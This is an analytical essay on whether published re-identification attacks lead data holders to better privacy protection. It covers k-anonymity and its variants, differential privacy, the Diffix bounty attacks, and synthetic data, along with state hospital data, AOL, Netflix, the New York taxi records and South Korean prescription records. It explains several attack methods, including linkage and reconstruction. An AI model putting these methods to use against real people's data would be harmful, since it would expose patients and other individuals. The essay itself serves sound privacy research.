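The people at risk also have much less control than software users. Someone who dislikes a browser's security record can install another, so a vendor that ignores its flaws may lose customers. Patients did not choose which details the state removed from their records, and they cannot move those records to a more careful health department. The state did not ask for their consent, because the files are useful to researchers only if they cover nearly every hospital stay. So even if publicity speeds up repairs by software companies, it may put less pressure on a public agency.

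The data holder may not even know whom to warn. A software company can announce a patch to everyone who uses its product. An agency that sold a file may have a list of the buyers, but unless it forbade copying and checked that they complied, it will not know who got copies from them.

Sweeney's best reply is that future releases can still improve. States publish new hospital data every year, and each file includes people who were not in the last one. If an attack on the 2011 file leads a state to remove the month of discharge from every later file, all later patients benefit. Rescorla's inequality omits this benefit because it covers one flaw in software that people already use. In a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla, the security researcher Ariel Waissbein argued similarly about software that the real benefit comes when the whole field learns from its mistakes and builds a theory around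 them.

The software evidence gives this reply only modest support. OpenBSD became safer largely because its developers kept fixing the same old code, which a data holder cannot do with data already released. A new data release is more like new code, and Shi and colleagues did not find that new code was reliably safer. However, a simple privacy rule such as "give only the year of birth" is much easier to follow than advice on writing secure software, and a law can require it.

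The old files can also make the new ones less private. Suppose a buyer has used the detailed 2011 file to identify a woman with a rare chronic illness. She returns to the same hospital the next year, and the state now publishes only her age group and the first three digits of her ZIP code. The buyer may still recognize her record from her diagnosis and hospital.

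## Did published attacks lead to better ways of protecting data?

In Sweeney's cycle, a published attack on one technique leads researchers to a better one. The early history of k-anonymity fits this. Sweeney and the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati proposed it in 1998, soon after the Weld match. Other researchers showed how to attack it, proposed a stronger version, and then showed how to attack that. During the same years, a mathematical attack on databases that answer questions led a different group of researchers to differential privacy.

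### Repairing k-anonymity

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the records of six women. It removes the names, shortens the ZIP codes and replaces each age with a ten-year band.

| Patient (not released) | True ZIP code and age | Released ZIP code and age | Diagnosis (released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 02138, 31 | 0213\*, 30–39 | Diabetes |
| Beth | 02139, 34 | 0213\*, 30–39 | Diabetes |
| Cleo | 02139, 38 | 0213\*, 30–39 | Diabetes |
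| Dora | 02141, 52 | 0214\*, 50–59 | Asthma |
| Ella | 02142, 55 | 0214\*, 50–59 | Hepatitis |
| Fay | 02142, 59 | 0214\*, 50–59 | Flu |

Every row shares its ZIP code and age band with two others, so the file is 3-anonymous. Someone who knows that Anna is 31 and lives in 02138 can narrow her record down only to three rows, so the method Sweeney used on Weld fails.

The attacker still learns Anna's diagnosis, because all three women in her group have diabetes. Researchers call this a homogeneity attack. In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity, which in its simplest form requires every group to contain at least l different diagnoses. To meet this requirement with l = 3, the hospital could merge the two groups and list all six women as "021\*\*, 30–59." The attacker would then know only that Anna had a 50% chance of having diabetes. But researchers using the data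 could no longer see that the younger women had diabetes and the older ones did not.

Counting the different values in a group ignores how common each one is. Suppose the file instead records whether each patient has HIV, and 1% of the hospital's patients do. If three of the six women have it, their group is as diverse as a yes-or-no column allows. But anyone who knows that Anna is in the group can raise their estimate of her chance of having HIV from 1% to 50%. In 2007 Ninghui Li and colleagues described this skewness attack and proposed t-closeness, which requires the mix of values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole file. If t is five percentage points, at most 6% of any group can have HIV, so the hospital would have to put the three women in a group of at least 50. The smaller t is, the less researchers can learn about who gets HIV, because every group looks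 more like the whole hospital.

These rules also apply to one release at a time. Suppose Anna was treated at two hospitals, and both publish files that are 3-anonymous and 3-diverse. In one file, the women in her group have diabetes, asthma and hepatitis. In the other, they have diabetes, migraine and anemia. If Anna's record lists the same condition in both files, it must be diabetes. Neither hospital could have prevented this alone, because neither knew how the other would group its patients. Srivatsava Ganta and colleagues described such composition attacks in 2008.

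Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that k-anonymized data can be exposed even when the holder treats every column, including the diagnosis, as a quasi-identifier. In that case, l-diversity and t-closeness amount to plain k-anonymity, and none of the earlier attacks works. Before Cohen's paper, defenders of k-anonymity could therefore still answer that the holder had misjudged which columns an attacker might know.

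His "downcoding" attack works because a sensible data holder coarsens data no more than necessary. Suppose the hospital's software can print ages in five-year or ten-year bands and must make records match in pairs. It releases otherwise identical records for two women, both with the age "30–39." If both women were 30 to 34, or both 35 to 39, the software could have printed the narrower band and the records would still have matched. So one woman must be 30 to 34 and the other 35 to 39. By the same reasoning, if the software blanks out the HIV column for both, exactly one of them has HIV.

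With many columns, these small inferences can add up to detailed records. Cohen proved that for some kinds of data, every k-anonymity method that coarsens no more than it must is vulnerable. An attacker can almost always recover hidden detail in at least three-eighths of the columns for a fixed share of the records. But he constructed the data to make the proof work and did not test any real software. As far as he knew, none of the free packages guarantees that it coarsens as little as possible. The proof therefore shows that k-anonymity depends on unstated assumptions about the data, but not that a typical hospital file is open to this attack.

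### The edX students

Cohen's other attack was on a real file. In 2014 Harvard and MIT published records of 476,532 students who had taken online courses on their edX platform. Experts in statistics and computer science prepared the file under the US student privacy law, with advice from the universities' lawyers. They made it 5-anonymous and also l-diverse, by requiring at least two different grades in each group.

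But the team applied 5-anonymity separately to 17 sets of columns. One set was the list of courses a student had enrolled in, and each of the other 16 covered a student's gender, birth year, country and number of forum posts in one course. An attacker who knew all these details together could single out 33,925 students, or 7.1%. Some of those matches could be wrong, because many students had left their gender or birth year blank, but 9,125 students were unique whatever the missing values were. Even the list of courses was not 5-anonymous as published, because the team had deleted some rows at a later step, which left 245 students with a combination of courses nobody else had.

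The team had not treated course certificates as quasi-identifiers, although students post them on LinkedIn. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to LinkedIn's recruiting tool and searched by hand for 135 students whose certificates made them easy to single out. He found three, each of whom had enrolled in a course that they did not finish, which an employer could now learn. He was 90% to 95% confident in the matches but could not confirm them because his university's ethics board told him not to contact the students.

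Cohen matched only three of 135 students, which is low recall, especially since he had picked them because they were exposed. The attack matters more as an answer to El Emam and his co-authors, who had argued that the known attacks were on data that had not been properly de-identified. The edX team had followed the rules and employed experts, but it protected each set of columns separately and left the combination unprotected, the kind of error Ganta and colleagues had described six years earlier. After Cohen reported his first match, Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted one.

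### Differential privacy

A data holder can answer questions about records without releasing them, but exact answers can still reveal everything in them. For example, if a hospital reports that the number of people taking antidepressants is one among Anna and Beth and two among Beth and Cleo, then Beth and Cleo take them and Anna does not.

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding a small error to every answer a database gives is not enough to protect the data. Cohen and Nissim (2018) explain in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* that the attacker asks how many people in each of many random groups have some trait. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people in the database, the attacker can work out who has the trait for nearly everyone. For 10,000 patients the square root is 100, so errors of about 10 would not protect them.

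The attacker assigns each patient an unknown value between 0 and 1 and uses a computer to find the values whose totals come closest to all the noisy answers. Each value is then rounded to "no" or "yes." Each answer rules out guesses that are too far off, and after enough answers the remaining guesses are almost identical to the truth. The attack does not depend on how any particular system is built, so a designer can't stop it by repairing one flaw. To prevent it, the system has to give less accurate answers or fewer of them.

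In 2006 Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith published a definition that sets the limit exactly. A release method M is differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The left side is the chance of getting one of the results in S when the method runs on D, and the right side includes the corresponding chance for D′. ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two chances can be. If ε is 0, the results are equally likely with or without Anna's record, so they reveal nothing about her. A larger ε allows a bigger difference.

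Suppose the hospital has 12 patients with HIV, including Anna, and wants to publish the count with ε = 0.5. Adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most 1, so the standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε, which is 2 here. The chance that the published figure is 14 or more is 18.4%. Without Anna, the true count would be 11 and the chance would be 11.2%. The ratio of the two chances is 1.65, or e^0.5, which is the most the definition allows.

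An attacker might already know about the other 11 patients and think it equally likely that Anna is or is not the twelfth. After seeing the published count, that attacker can be at most 62% sure either way. An attacker who started out 1% sure that she was the twelfth could get to 1.6%. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows, so a new voter list or a leaked customer file cannot weaken the guarantee. Ohm's worry that a released file becomes easier to attack as outside data accumulates therefore does not apply to the published count.

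The protection also weakens predictably as the holder publishes more. The ε values add up, so ten such counts have a total ε of 5, and the allowed ratio rises from 1.65 to about 148. The holder can set a limit on the total in advance, known as a privacy budget, and stop publishing on reaching it. With k-anonymity, a second release can completely undo the protection of the first, and the holder has no such total to track.

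Differential privacy does not prevent people from learning general facts that apply to Anna. If a study finds that most women in her town have high blood pressure, a neighbor can guess that she does too, but the neighbor could have guessed the same even if Anna had not taken part.

The definition also lets the data holder choose ε, and a large value guarantees very little. A hospital could publish each patient's HIV status, flipping each answer with a probability of one in ten. This satisfies the definition with ε of about 2.2, yet about nine in ten published answers are true. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, use a similar calculation to argue that the worst-case guarantee is nearly meaningless at the values some organizations choose, such as the roughly 19.6 in the 2020 US census. Real attacks may be much less successful than the guarantee allows, but then the protection comes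 from something else.

Faulty software can also break the guarantee. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes attacks that use error messages and response times to reconstruct millions of records exactly. They worked even on a differentially private system with ε below 1, because the formula for differential privacy covers the published answers but not how long the computer takes to produce them.

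### Diffix

Diffix is a commercial system for protecting data that Aircloak, a German startup, developed with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. It is a favorable test of Sweeney's cycle because Aircloak invited strangers to attack it, which few data holders do, and could update the software after an attack.

Diffix sits between an analyst and a database, and lets the analyst ask any number of questions. It suppresses results that cover too few people and adds noise to the rest. The noise is "sticky," meaning the same question always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't average it away by asking again. Diffix also adds more noise for each condition in a question. This was meant to stop attacks like Dinur and Nissim's, because an attacker who picks a random group by listing its members one by one needs many conditions and gets a very noisy answer.

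From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for a successful attack on its anonymization system. *Diffix-Birch* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2018) describes the version being tested, which already had defenses against a list of known attacks. In an interview with Vallet (2018), *We can achieve very good anonymity and still provide useful analytics*, Aircloak co-founder Paul Francis said that 35 attackers had asked for accounts and sent more than 30 million queries, and that two attacks had succeeded.

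Cohen and Nissim carried out one of these attacks on a bank's loan records, trying to work out which loans had a particular status. They selected an arbitrary half of the clients with a single condition rather than a list. The condition multiplied each client number by 2, raised the result to the power 0.7, and included the client only if the third decimal digit was below 5. Changing the multiplier and power produced different halves. Because each question had only a few conditions, Diffix added little noise. Cohen and Nissim asked 3,500 questions about each of four batches of clients and correctly determined whether the loan had that status for all 455 clients. Nissim had co-invented differential privacy, a rival approach, so he was not a neutral judge of Diffix, but Aircloak itself verified the attack.

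Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, exploited the noise itself. Part of the noise depended on which people an answer covered, so comparing the noise in several answers gave clues about who was in the group. They could also get fresh noise for the same question by adding dummy conditions that didn't change its meaning. On four real datasets, they inferred a private fact about at least 93% of the people with 93% to 97% accuracy, typically using about 300 queries per person.

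Aircloak reported in August 2018 that it had fixed both attacks from the bounty program. The updated system labels a column "isolating" if at least 80% of its values each belong to only one person, and tightly restricts calculations on it. *Specification of Diffix Dogwood* (Francis, 2021) lists many other restrictions and the attacks that prompted them. For example, to block dummy conditions, Diffix rejects a condition that excludes a value unless that value is among the most common in its column.

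In the summer of 2020 Aircloak ran a second program, and Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman broke Diffix again with essentially the method that Cohen and Nissim had used. They could no longer use client numbers, so they used the latitude of taxi pickups. Too few latitudes were unique across the whole table for Diffix to label the column as isolating. But among about 450 rides with certain distances, every latitude was different, so calculations on it could pick out arbitrary halves of those rides. They recovered passengers' payment methods with more than 95% accuracy. They also recovered about 90% of the Social Security numbers in full by guessing one digit at a time.

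Aircloak responded by banning arithmetic inside rounding functions, which both attacks had used. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, praised the company's openness but pointed out that the ban does not rule out other ways of picking arbitrary groups. They warned that this cycle of attack and repair "may never terminate."

The cycle of attacks and fixes ended, or at least paused, when Diffix's developers gave up most of its features and released Elm, a version that can do little more than count people in broad categories. In *Diffix Elm*, Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that Diffix had never come into wide use because it was hard to install, privacy officers found it difficult to evaluate, and its restrictions frustrated analysts. The developers tested Elm against every attack they knew of and judged it stronger than k-anonymity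 but weaker than differential privacy with a small ε.

The bounty programs made Diffix safer, and Aircloak had fixes for the 2018 attacks within about three months of the program's end. But each fix blocked one way of carrying out a general attack that Dinur and Nissim had published in 2003. Francis accepts this as a necessary part of making a useful product. He told Vallet that differential privacy yields tools with very little practical value, and that better ideas will emerge only if people can live with some uncertainty and occasional setbacks. That argument is harder to sustain because Diffix itself lacks users, although its developers blame its complexity rather than its weaknesses.

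### Synthetic data

Many organizations now hope to avoid re-identification by publishing synthetic data. A program learns the patterns in real records and makes up new records that follow them. No row belongs to a real person, so there seems to be nobody to re-identify. *SynDiffix* (2023), for instance, generates such records using Diffix's noise and suppression.

A program that generates synthetic data can still copy too much from the real records it learned from. Vendors often check for this by measuring how far each synthetic record is from the nearest of those real records. They do the same for a separate set of real records that the program never saw, and the data passes if the synthetic records are no closer than the unseen ones.

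Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, showed that data can pass this test and still leak. They generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older kinds of program, and in seven of the nine set-ups every dataset passed. They then ran membership inference attacks, choosing people with unusual records as targets. For some targets the attacks scored above 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always being right about who was in the original data. Datasets that passed were as easy to attack as those that failed, so the test was almost useless even as a rough guide. With newer diffusion models, the attacks could pick out more than 10% of the people in the original data with no false alarms.

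In 2026 Golob and colleagues compared 14 attacks on 13 ways of producing a release, including two older de-identification methods. Their attacks had won a 2025 contest run by NIST. The attacker knows a few quasi-identifiers for each person and tries to fill in the rest of the record. The score is a percentage that gives more credit for guessing rare values correctly. These are the best results on 10,000 records from a standard set of US census data:

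| What the holder releases | Score of the best attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing useful (attacker guesses the most common value) | about 10 |
| Synthetic data with differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | 16 |
| Synthetic data with differential privacy, ε = 1 | 24 |
| Synthetic data with differential privacy, ε = 1,000 | 27 |
| Synthetic data from a diffusion model | 40 |
| Real records after deleting rare ones to reach k-anonymity | 56 |

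Deleting rare records did worst because the remaining rows are real, so the attacker can often look people up. Raising ε above about 10, which weakens the guarantee, made little difference to this attack. Golob and colleagues explain that these programs capture only simple patterns, so adding less noise gives the attacker little more to recover. Membership inference keeps getting easier up to an ε of 1,000, so the table does not show that a large ε is safe.

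A high score is not always a breach of someone's privacy, either. Golob and colleagues ran the same attacks on people who were not in the original data, and the attacks did nearly as well on most releases. Most of what the attacker infers is a pattern in the population, such as the link between education and income, which the holder presumably wants researchers to find. The rest comes from individual records and affects some people more than others, with the diffusion model exposing people with rare characteristics most.

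Researchers and vendors have begun to test synthetic data by attacking it. Three months after Yao and colleagues published, *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) reported membership attacks on a generator from the company MOSTLY AI, with and without differential privacy. *CoRTeC* (2026), which proposes a new differentially private method, includes four such attacks. This change can't all be attributed to Yao and colleagues, because the practice was already spreading and a free toolkit for it existed. Distance checks remain more popular, according to *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026), because a proper attack may require training many extra models. A company that refreshes billions of records every week may not have time to train them.

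A group at the University of Vermont tested an attack on its own data before releasing any of it. The study had recorded the sleep, heart rate and stress of about 600 first-year students, who wore sensor rings and filled in surveys. Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025), in *Aim High, Stay Private*, showed that simple linkage could re-identify students in the de-identified data. So they published a synthetic version with ε = 5 instead, after checking that it still supported the kinds of analysis researchers had done on the original.

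### Did the cycle lead to differential privacy?

Supporters of Sweeney's view can point to differential privacy as a clear success. This definition of privacy holds against any outside list an attacker might have. Researchers developed it less than ten years after the Weld match, and Cohen and Nissim say that reconstruction attacks published from 2003 onward guided the work that led to it. Encryption similarly advanced faster once attackers and designers agreed on what counted as a break.

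However, differential privacy did not come from fixing the flaws in l-diversity and t-closeness, since it appeared in the same year as l-diversity and a year before t-closeness. The repairs to k-anonymity did not converge on anything. Cohen lists more than a dozen variants, each meant to close some gap, and his downcoding attack applies to all of them. Diffix went through several rounds of repair and became simpler mainly by dropping features.

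This second account fits the evidence better, but publication can still help, because the breakthrough also began with an attack. The two attacks differed in how much they ruled out. The Weld match showed that one file leaked, and a data holder could respond by making a few columns less precise. Dinur and Nissim showed that any system giving enough accurate answers would leak, so their readers had to decide how much leakage to accept and find a way to measure it. Publishing more attacks like the Weld match would probably have produced more rules like l-diversity.

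Attacks are still useful now that the definition exists. They have exposed software that failed to deliver its guarantee and vendors' tests that passed leaky data. In a later review, Gadotti and colleagues recommend combining modern techniques with regular attacks to check them, according to the abstract carried by the Living Library, a research digest.

Powar and Beresford, in *SoK*, doubt that searching for guarantees was the right response. They reviewed 94 attacks on datasets and found that computer scientists usually reacted by proving protection against the latest kind of attack, under narrow assumptions that data holders struggle to meet. They would rather have holders estimate which linkages are likely and reduce the risk, as data protection law generally requires. Their criticism is fair for many techniques but weaker against differential privacy, which makes no assumption about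 what the attacker knows. The main difficulty with differential privacy is the one Francis raises, that a small ε can make the data too noisy to use.

The better techniques have also been slow to replace the old ones. Cohen wrote in 2022 that data holders still widely used k-anonymity and its relatives, though he gave no figures. There seems to be no count of how many released datasets rely on each method. The edX team chose k-anonymity eight years after differential privacy appeared. It picked groups of five because US Department of Education guidance treats three as the minimum and mentions five or ten as safer. A data holder can follow such a rule with free software and explain it to a lawyer in one sentence. Researchers are also used to working with the resulting file, in which each row describes a real person, whereas differentially private data gives them noisy totals or records of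 invented people.

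## What did data holders do after their data was attacked?

Better privacy techniques protect people only if data holders use them. Sweeney's main evidence that an attack can push a data holder to change is Washington State, which rewrote its rules within about a year of her attack on its hospital records.

### The Washington experiment

The state's 2011 file cost $50 and contained 648,384 records. Each record described a hospital stay in 88 fields, including the patient's five-digit ZIP code, sex, race, age in years and months, hospital, month of discharge, length of stay and diagnoses. The file gave no names or street addresses.

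Sweeney got the names from an archive of Washington newspapers for 2011, where she found 66 stories about people in the hospital, most of them hurt in road accidents or assaults. The stories identified 90 people, nine of whom had gone to hospitals in Oregon or Idaho, which left 81. A typical story gave the person's name, age, home town and hospital, and the date and type of accident. Sweeney then looked up each person's date of birth and ZIP code in an online public records service, which charged a few dollars or less per search.

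One story described a 60-year-old man from the town of Soap Lake who crashed his motorcycle on October 18 and went to Sacred Heart hospital. The state's file left out admission dates, but Sweeney could work out a range. A patient discharged in October after six days must have arrived between September 25 and October 25. Only one record matched those dates and the man's hospital, sex, ZIP code, age in months and type of accident.

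Sweeney's program accepted a match only when exactly one record fitted. If none did, it searched again without one or two of the details, in case the newspaper had got them wrong. It matched 35 of the 81 people, or 43%. Another 10 fitted two records each, 11 fitted three or more, and 25 fitted none. Ten of the 35 matched records also mentioned matters such as sexually transmitted disease, drug dependency or alcohol use, although most of these patients were in the hospital because of a road accident.

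Sweeney also hired a temporary worker with no training in computing, statistics or medicine, and gave her two days to identify five people whom the program could not match on every detail. The worker found all five. The program had failed on a soccer player because his record listed his club's ZIP code instead of his own.

To check the matches, Sweeney gave all 35 to a Bloomberg News reporter, who chose 14 people to call and reached eight. All eight confirmed that the record was theirs. The paper's abstract, however, states that an independent party verified every match. Eight confirmations out of eight make it very unlikely that most of the matches were wrong, but some could have been. If nine of the 35 had been wrong, eight picked at random would all have been right about 7% of the time.

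### What Washington changed

On June 4, 2013, Bloomberg reported that Sweeney had matched known patients to records in Washington State's health data. Soon afterward, the state stopped distributing the file and wrote a confidentiality agreement for every buyer to sign. *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (Sweeney, 2013) came out that July. The state therefore acted on a news story, about two years before the journal article appeared in September 2015.

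The legislature changed the law the next spring. At the February hearing, supporters of the bill pointed out that a news organization had recently identified patients by combining the hospital data with other public data (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill Report ESSB 6265*, 2014). This is strong evidence that the published attack mattered, because supporters gave it as a reason for the change. The bill also dealt with agencies that receive medical records by accident, so lawmakers might have passed some version of it anyway.

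Washington already had a confidential version of the data for approved researchers and government agencies. The file that Sweeney bought was the version it considered safe to sell. According to Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6265* (2014), the new law, in force from July 2014, created three levels:

- Files with direct identifiers, such as names, go only to government agencies and to researchers approved by the state's ethics board.
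- Files with quasi-identifiers, such as age and ZIP code, go to anyone who signs an agreement about how to use and protect them.
- Files with neither are open to all.

A rule that took effect in October 2015 made the requirements for the open level more precise. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Release of data files and data use agreements*, the state must either delete the quasi-identifiers or coarsen them until every remaining combination appears at least ten times. This is k-anonymity with a k of 10, twice the value the edX team used. The state kept the requirement when it revised the rule in 2022.

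The Washington State Department of Health's *Comprehensive Hospital Abstract Reporting System (CHARS)* still offers a free download of the open file for every year from 2014 to 2025. The state improved its protection without ending public access, as Sweeney wanted.

Sweeney reports that only applicants who pass a review can now get all the fields she used. But under the rule, the state can give the middle-level file, which may include five-digit ZIP code, age in years and month of discharge, to anyone who signs a promise not to identify patients. Doug Klunder of the American Civil Liberties Union objected to this at the 2014 hearing, calling the bill an inadequate answer because a buyer could still identify patients fairly easily and the state had no way to enforce the promise.

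The agreement could also prevent the next round of Sweeney's cycle. Buyers must promise not to identify anyone, so a researcher who repeated her experiment on the middle file would break the agreement. A company that did the same in secret would break it too, but would probably go unnoticed.

### Did other states follow?

Only three of the 33 states that shared hospital records met the federal Safe Harbor standard in every field. But Hooley and Sweeney, in *Survey of Publicly Available State Health Databases*, found that 13 of the 33 were at least as strict as the standard on patients' demographic details, and most of those 13 fell short only on other fields.

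After its June story, Bloomberg asked health agencies in all 50 states whether they were changing anything. Health Data Management's *States Review Rules After Patients Identified Via Health Records* gives the answers:

| Answer in 2013 | States |
|---|---|
| Began a privacy audit because of the story | Washington, Tennessee, Nevada, Arizona |
| Already had a review under way | California, Illinois, New Jersey, Massachusetts, Connecticut, Nebraska, Alaska |
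| Had made no change and planned no review | 18 states |
| Did not collect or sell the data | 3 states |
| Did not reply | The rest |

A published attack can alert a data holder to a risk it didn't know about, as happened in Nevada. Joseph Greenway, who ran the state's sales of hospital records, told Bloomberg 16 years after the Weld match that he had never heard of anyone re-identifying people from limited data and public information. Nevada began to question buyers more closely and became less likely to approve requests for sensitive details.

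Most states seem to have done nothing lasting. In October 2017 Sweeney told a conference that California was the only state besides Washington that had moved to levels of access (Black, 2017, *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy, One State at a Time*). A year later she and three colleagues similarly reported that 28 of the 30 states that had been less strict than the federal standard had not changed.

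California is also weaker evidence for publication than it looks. It told Bloomberg that its review was already under way, so the attack did not start the review, though it may have hurried it or influenced its result. However, the count of 28 probably misses smaller changes. For example, it cannot account for Nevada's stricter screening of buyers unless Nevada was one of the few states that already met the standard.

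Few states besides Washington gave patients' ages in months, so officials in some other states believed the attack on Washington's data would fail on their own and did nothing.

### The Maine and Vermont attack

*Risks to Patient Privacy*, by Yoo, Thaler and colleagues including Sweeney, tested that belief by repeating the newspaper method on data from two states that gave less detail. Maine reported the patient's age in years, town and quarter of admission. Vermont reported only an age group, a group of ZIP codes and the quarter. The team then removed more detail from both files to meet the Safe Harbor standard and tried again.

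| | Maine | Vermont |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 105,808 hospital stays, 2010 | 268,984 emergency visits, 2011 |
| Price | $1,125 | Free |
| People named in news stories | 244 | 47 |
| Matched in the file as released | 69 (28.3%) | 16 (34%) |
| Matched after redaction to Safe Harbor | 8 (3.3%) | 5 (10.6%) |

Officials in Maine and Vermont were wrong to think their data was safe, although both states had lower match rates than Washington's 43%. One matched record belonged to a college student hit by a car and listed a history of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress.

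These figures are less certain than Washington's because the researchers did not contact any patients. They assumed that their matches were about as accurate as the earlier ones, but the Maine results give reason to doubt this. In Maine, 47 people fitted exactly one record by hospital, town, sex, age and quarter, but only 26 still matched when the researchers compared the diagnoses and other details with the news stories. Nobody knows how many false matches this comparison missed. Many people whom the newspapers described as taken to the hospital had probably gone home the same day. They would not be in Maine's file of admitted patients, but a stranger of the same age and sex from the same town might be. The total is also unclear, because the paper's two groups of confirmed matches, 26 and 35, add up to 61, not 69. With 61 matches, the rate would be 25%.

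Yoo and colleagues concluded that Safe Harbor is a bare minimum, since they could still match some patients after applying it. But their results can also be read more favorably. Safe Harbor, which policymakers wrote after the Weld match, blocked 61 of 69 matches in Maine and 11 of 16 in Vermont. If the other states had adopted it, most of this newspaper attack would have failed. Vermont's remaining match rate of 10.6% is based on only five people out of 47, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 23%.

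Both states later tightened their rules, but the attack cannot explain Maine's change. The Maine Health Data Organization's draft *Release of Data to the Public* (2014) already described three levels of data four years before the attack appeared, and Maine adopted the rules in 2016. It now publishes a list of who asks for data and lets the public comment on requests. Yoo and colleagues praised the change but noted that even the lowest level included the quarter of admission, which their method had used. They also counted Maine among the 28 states that had not changed, so the count must cover the period before 2016 or ignore changes of this kind.

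Vermont fits the cycle somewhat better. The researchers could download its data from a public website without applying or signing anything. In *Rule 9.000 Data Release* (2021), the Green Mountain Care Board, the state's health care regulator, proposed a formal rule for releasing hospital data, which contract terms had governed until then. The board's *GMCB VUHDDS Data Use and Disclosure Manual* makes the public files available only on request, to people who promise not to identify patients or link the files to other data. The list of fields in the Vermont Department of Health's *Hospital Discharge Data* no longer includes the ZIP code group or the quarter of admission, which the researchers had used. The timing and the choice of fields suggest that the attack had some influence, though none of these documents gives it as a reason.

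A promise not to identify patients may do little on its own. According to the same page, Vermont's conditions of use had prohibited attempts to identify them since at least 2002, but the prohibition did not make the data any harder to match.

Restricting access also causes problems for states like Vermont that rely on their neighbors' data. Many Vermonters go to hospitals in other states. In 2009, about 9,000 of Vermont residents' 52,000 hospital stays were in New Hampshire. The Vermont Department of Health says it has received no data from Massachusetts since 2013 because Massachusetts changed its release policies. Massachusetts was one of the states already reviewing its rules that year. Without complete records from its neighbors, Vermont could not calculate accurate hospitalization rates for its residents in its reports for 2010 to 2020.

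### AOL and Netflix

Companies can respond faster than states because they do not need a new law, but in the two most famous cases, the companies shared less data and did not adopt better privacy techniques.

In early August 2006 the internet company AOL posted 20 million searches by about 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced each username with a number, but each person's searches were still grouped together, and people often search for their own names, neighborhoods and illnesses. Bloggers noticed, and AOL took the file down within days. Other people had already copied it, and AOL could not get the copies back. After the takedown, the *New York Times* identified one of the users, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia. According to *Concerning the Re-Identification of Consumer Information*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, AOL dismissed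 the researcher responsible and its chief technology officer resigned.

AOL withdrew its data because readers could see what was in it, about two days before a newspaper story first named a user. The case is therefore poor evidence that publishing a re-identification makes a data holder act. The story probably did more to warn other companies.

Netflix took much longer to respond. In October 2006 it published film ratings by about 500,000 customers and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings better than its own system. It removed the customers' names but kept the dates of the ratings. Within weeks, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas, circulated a paper showing that someone who knew roughly when and how a customer had rated six films could single out that customer's record 99% of the time. To show that they could also identify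 customers by name, they compared the file with a few dozen public profiles on the film website IMDb and found two strong matches, which Netflix never confirmed.

Netflix continued its contest after the attack and awarded the prize in 2009. It then planned a second contest that would also release customers' ages, sexes and ZIP codes, which suggests it had learned little from the attack about how such details can be combined to identify people. In December 2009 customers sued under a federal law that protects video rental records, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also raised concerns. Netflix cancelled the second contest in March 2010, settled the lawsuit and reached an understanding with the FTC about how it would use customer data.

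Netflix responded about three years and five months after the attack, but only three months after the lawsuit. The paper seems to have mattered because it gave the customers and the FTC their argument, and Netflix responded once the weakness could cost it money. It dropped its plan to release a second dataset, so researchers lost that data and customers avoided further exposure, but tens of thousands of contestants had already been able to download the first file.

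### New York taxis and South Korean prescriptions

In two other cases the holder had tried to hide identifying numbers by scrambling them, and the scrambling was easy to undo.

In 2014 New York City's taxi regulator answered a freedom of information request with records of about 173 million taxi trips from 2013. It had replaced the taxi and driver license numbers with hashes, strings of characters produced by a function that is very hard to reverse. But only about 20 million license numbers were possible. That June the software engineer Vijay Pandurangan hashed all of them and matched the results to the records, which took minutes on an ordinary computer. Anyone could then see where a given driver had worked and estimate the driver's earnings.

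The data exposed passengers too. That September, Anthony Tockar, an intern at a data company, used dated photographs of celebrities getting into taxis to find their trips, including the destinations and fares. He also showed that the exact coordinates of late-night trips from a strip club led to particular houses, which repairing the hash would not have prevented.

The city fixed both problems in its later releases. When it began to publish trip records itself in 2015, it left out the license numbers, and in July 2016 it replaced exact coordinates with about 260 zones. Researchers still get every trip, though they can no longer study individual street corners. This is the clearest case of a holder that kept publishing and improved its privacy protection. The changes took about two years, and the 2013 file is still in circulation.

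The South Korean case involved the 13-digit national identity number that each resident has. It starts with the date of birth, followed by a digit for sex and century, and ends with a check digit calculated from the others. Companies there sold prescription records to an international health data firm after replacing the digits with letters according to a fixed pattern. In September 2015 Sweeney and Ji Su Yoo published an attack on the records of 23,163 South Koreans who had died. They recovered every number, using two different methods. The structure of the numbers made it possible to work out the pattern. For example, the third digit is the first digit of a month, so it can only be 0 or 1.

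It is unclear whether publishing the attack changed anything. South Korean prosecutors had already charged people at several companies that July with trading prescription records without patients' consent, so any company that changed its methods afterward could have been responding to the criminal case.

### Sorting the responses

The table groups these cases and the edX student records by what the data holder did. Washington appears under two headings because it did two things.

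| Outcome | Case | What the holder did | Time from published attack to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better protection | New York taxis, 2014 | Removed license numbers, then replaced coordinates with zones | About two years for the zones |
| Better protection | Washington, 2013 | Required at least ten matching records in the open file | Two years and four months |
| Better protection | edX students | Replaced the file with a heavily redacted one | Not known; Cohen had reported a match privately |
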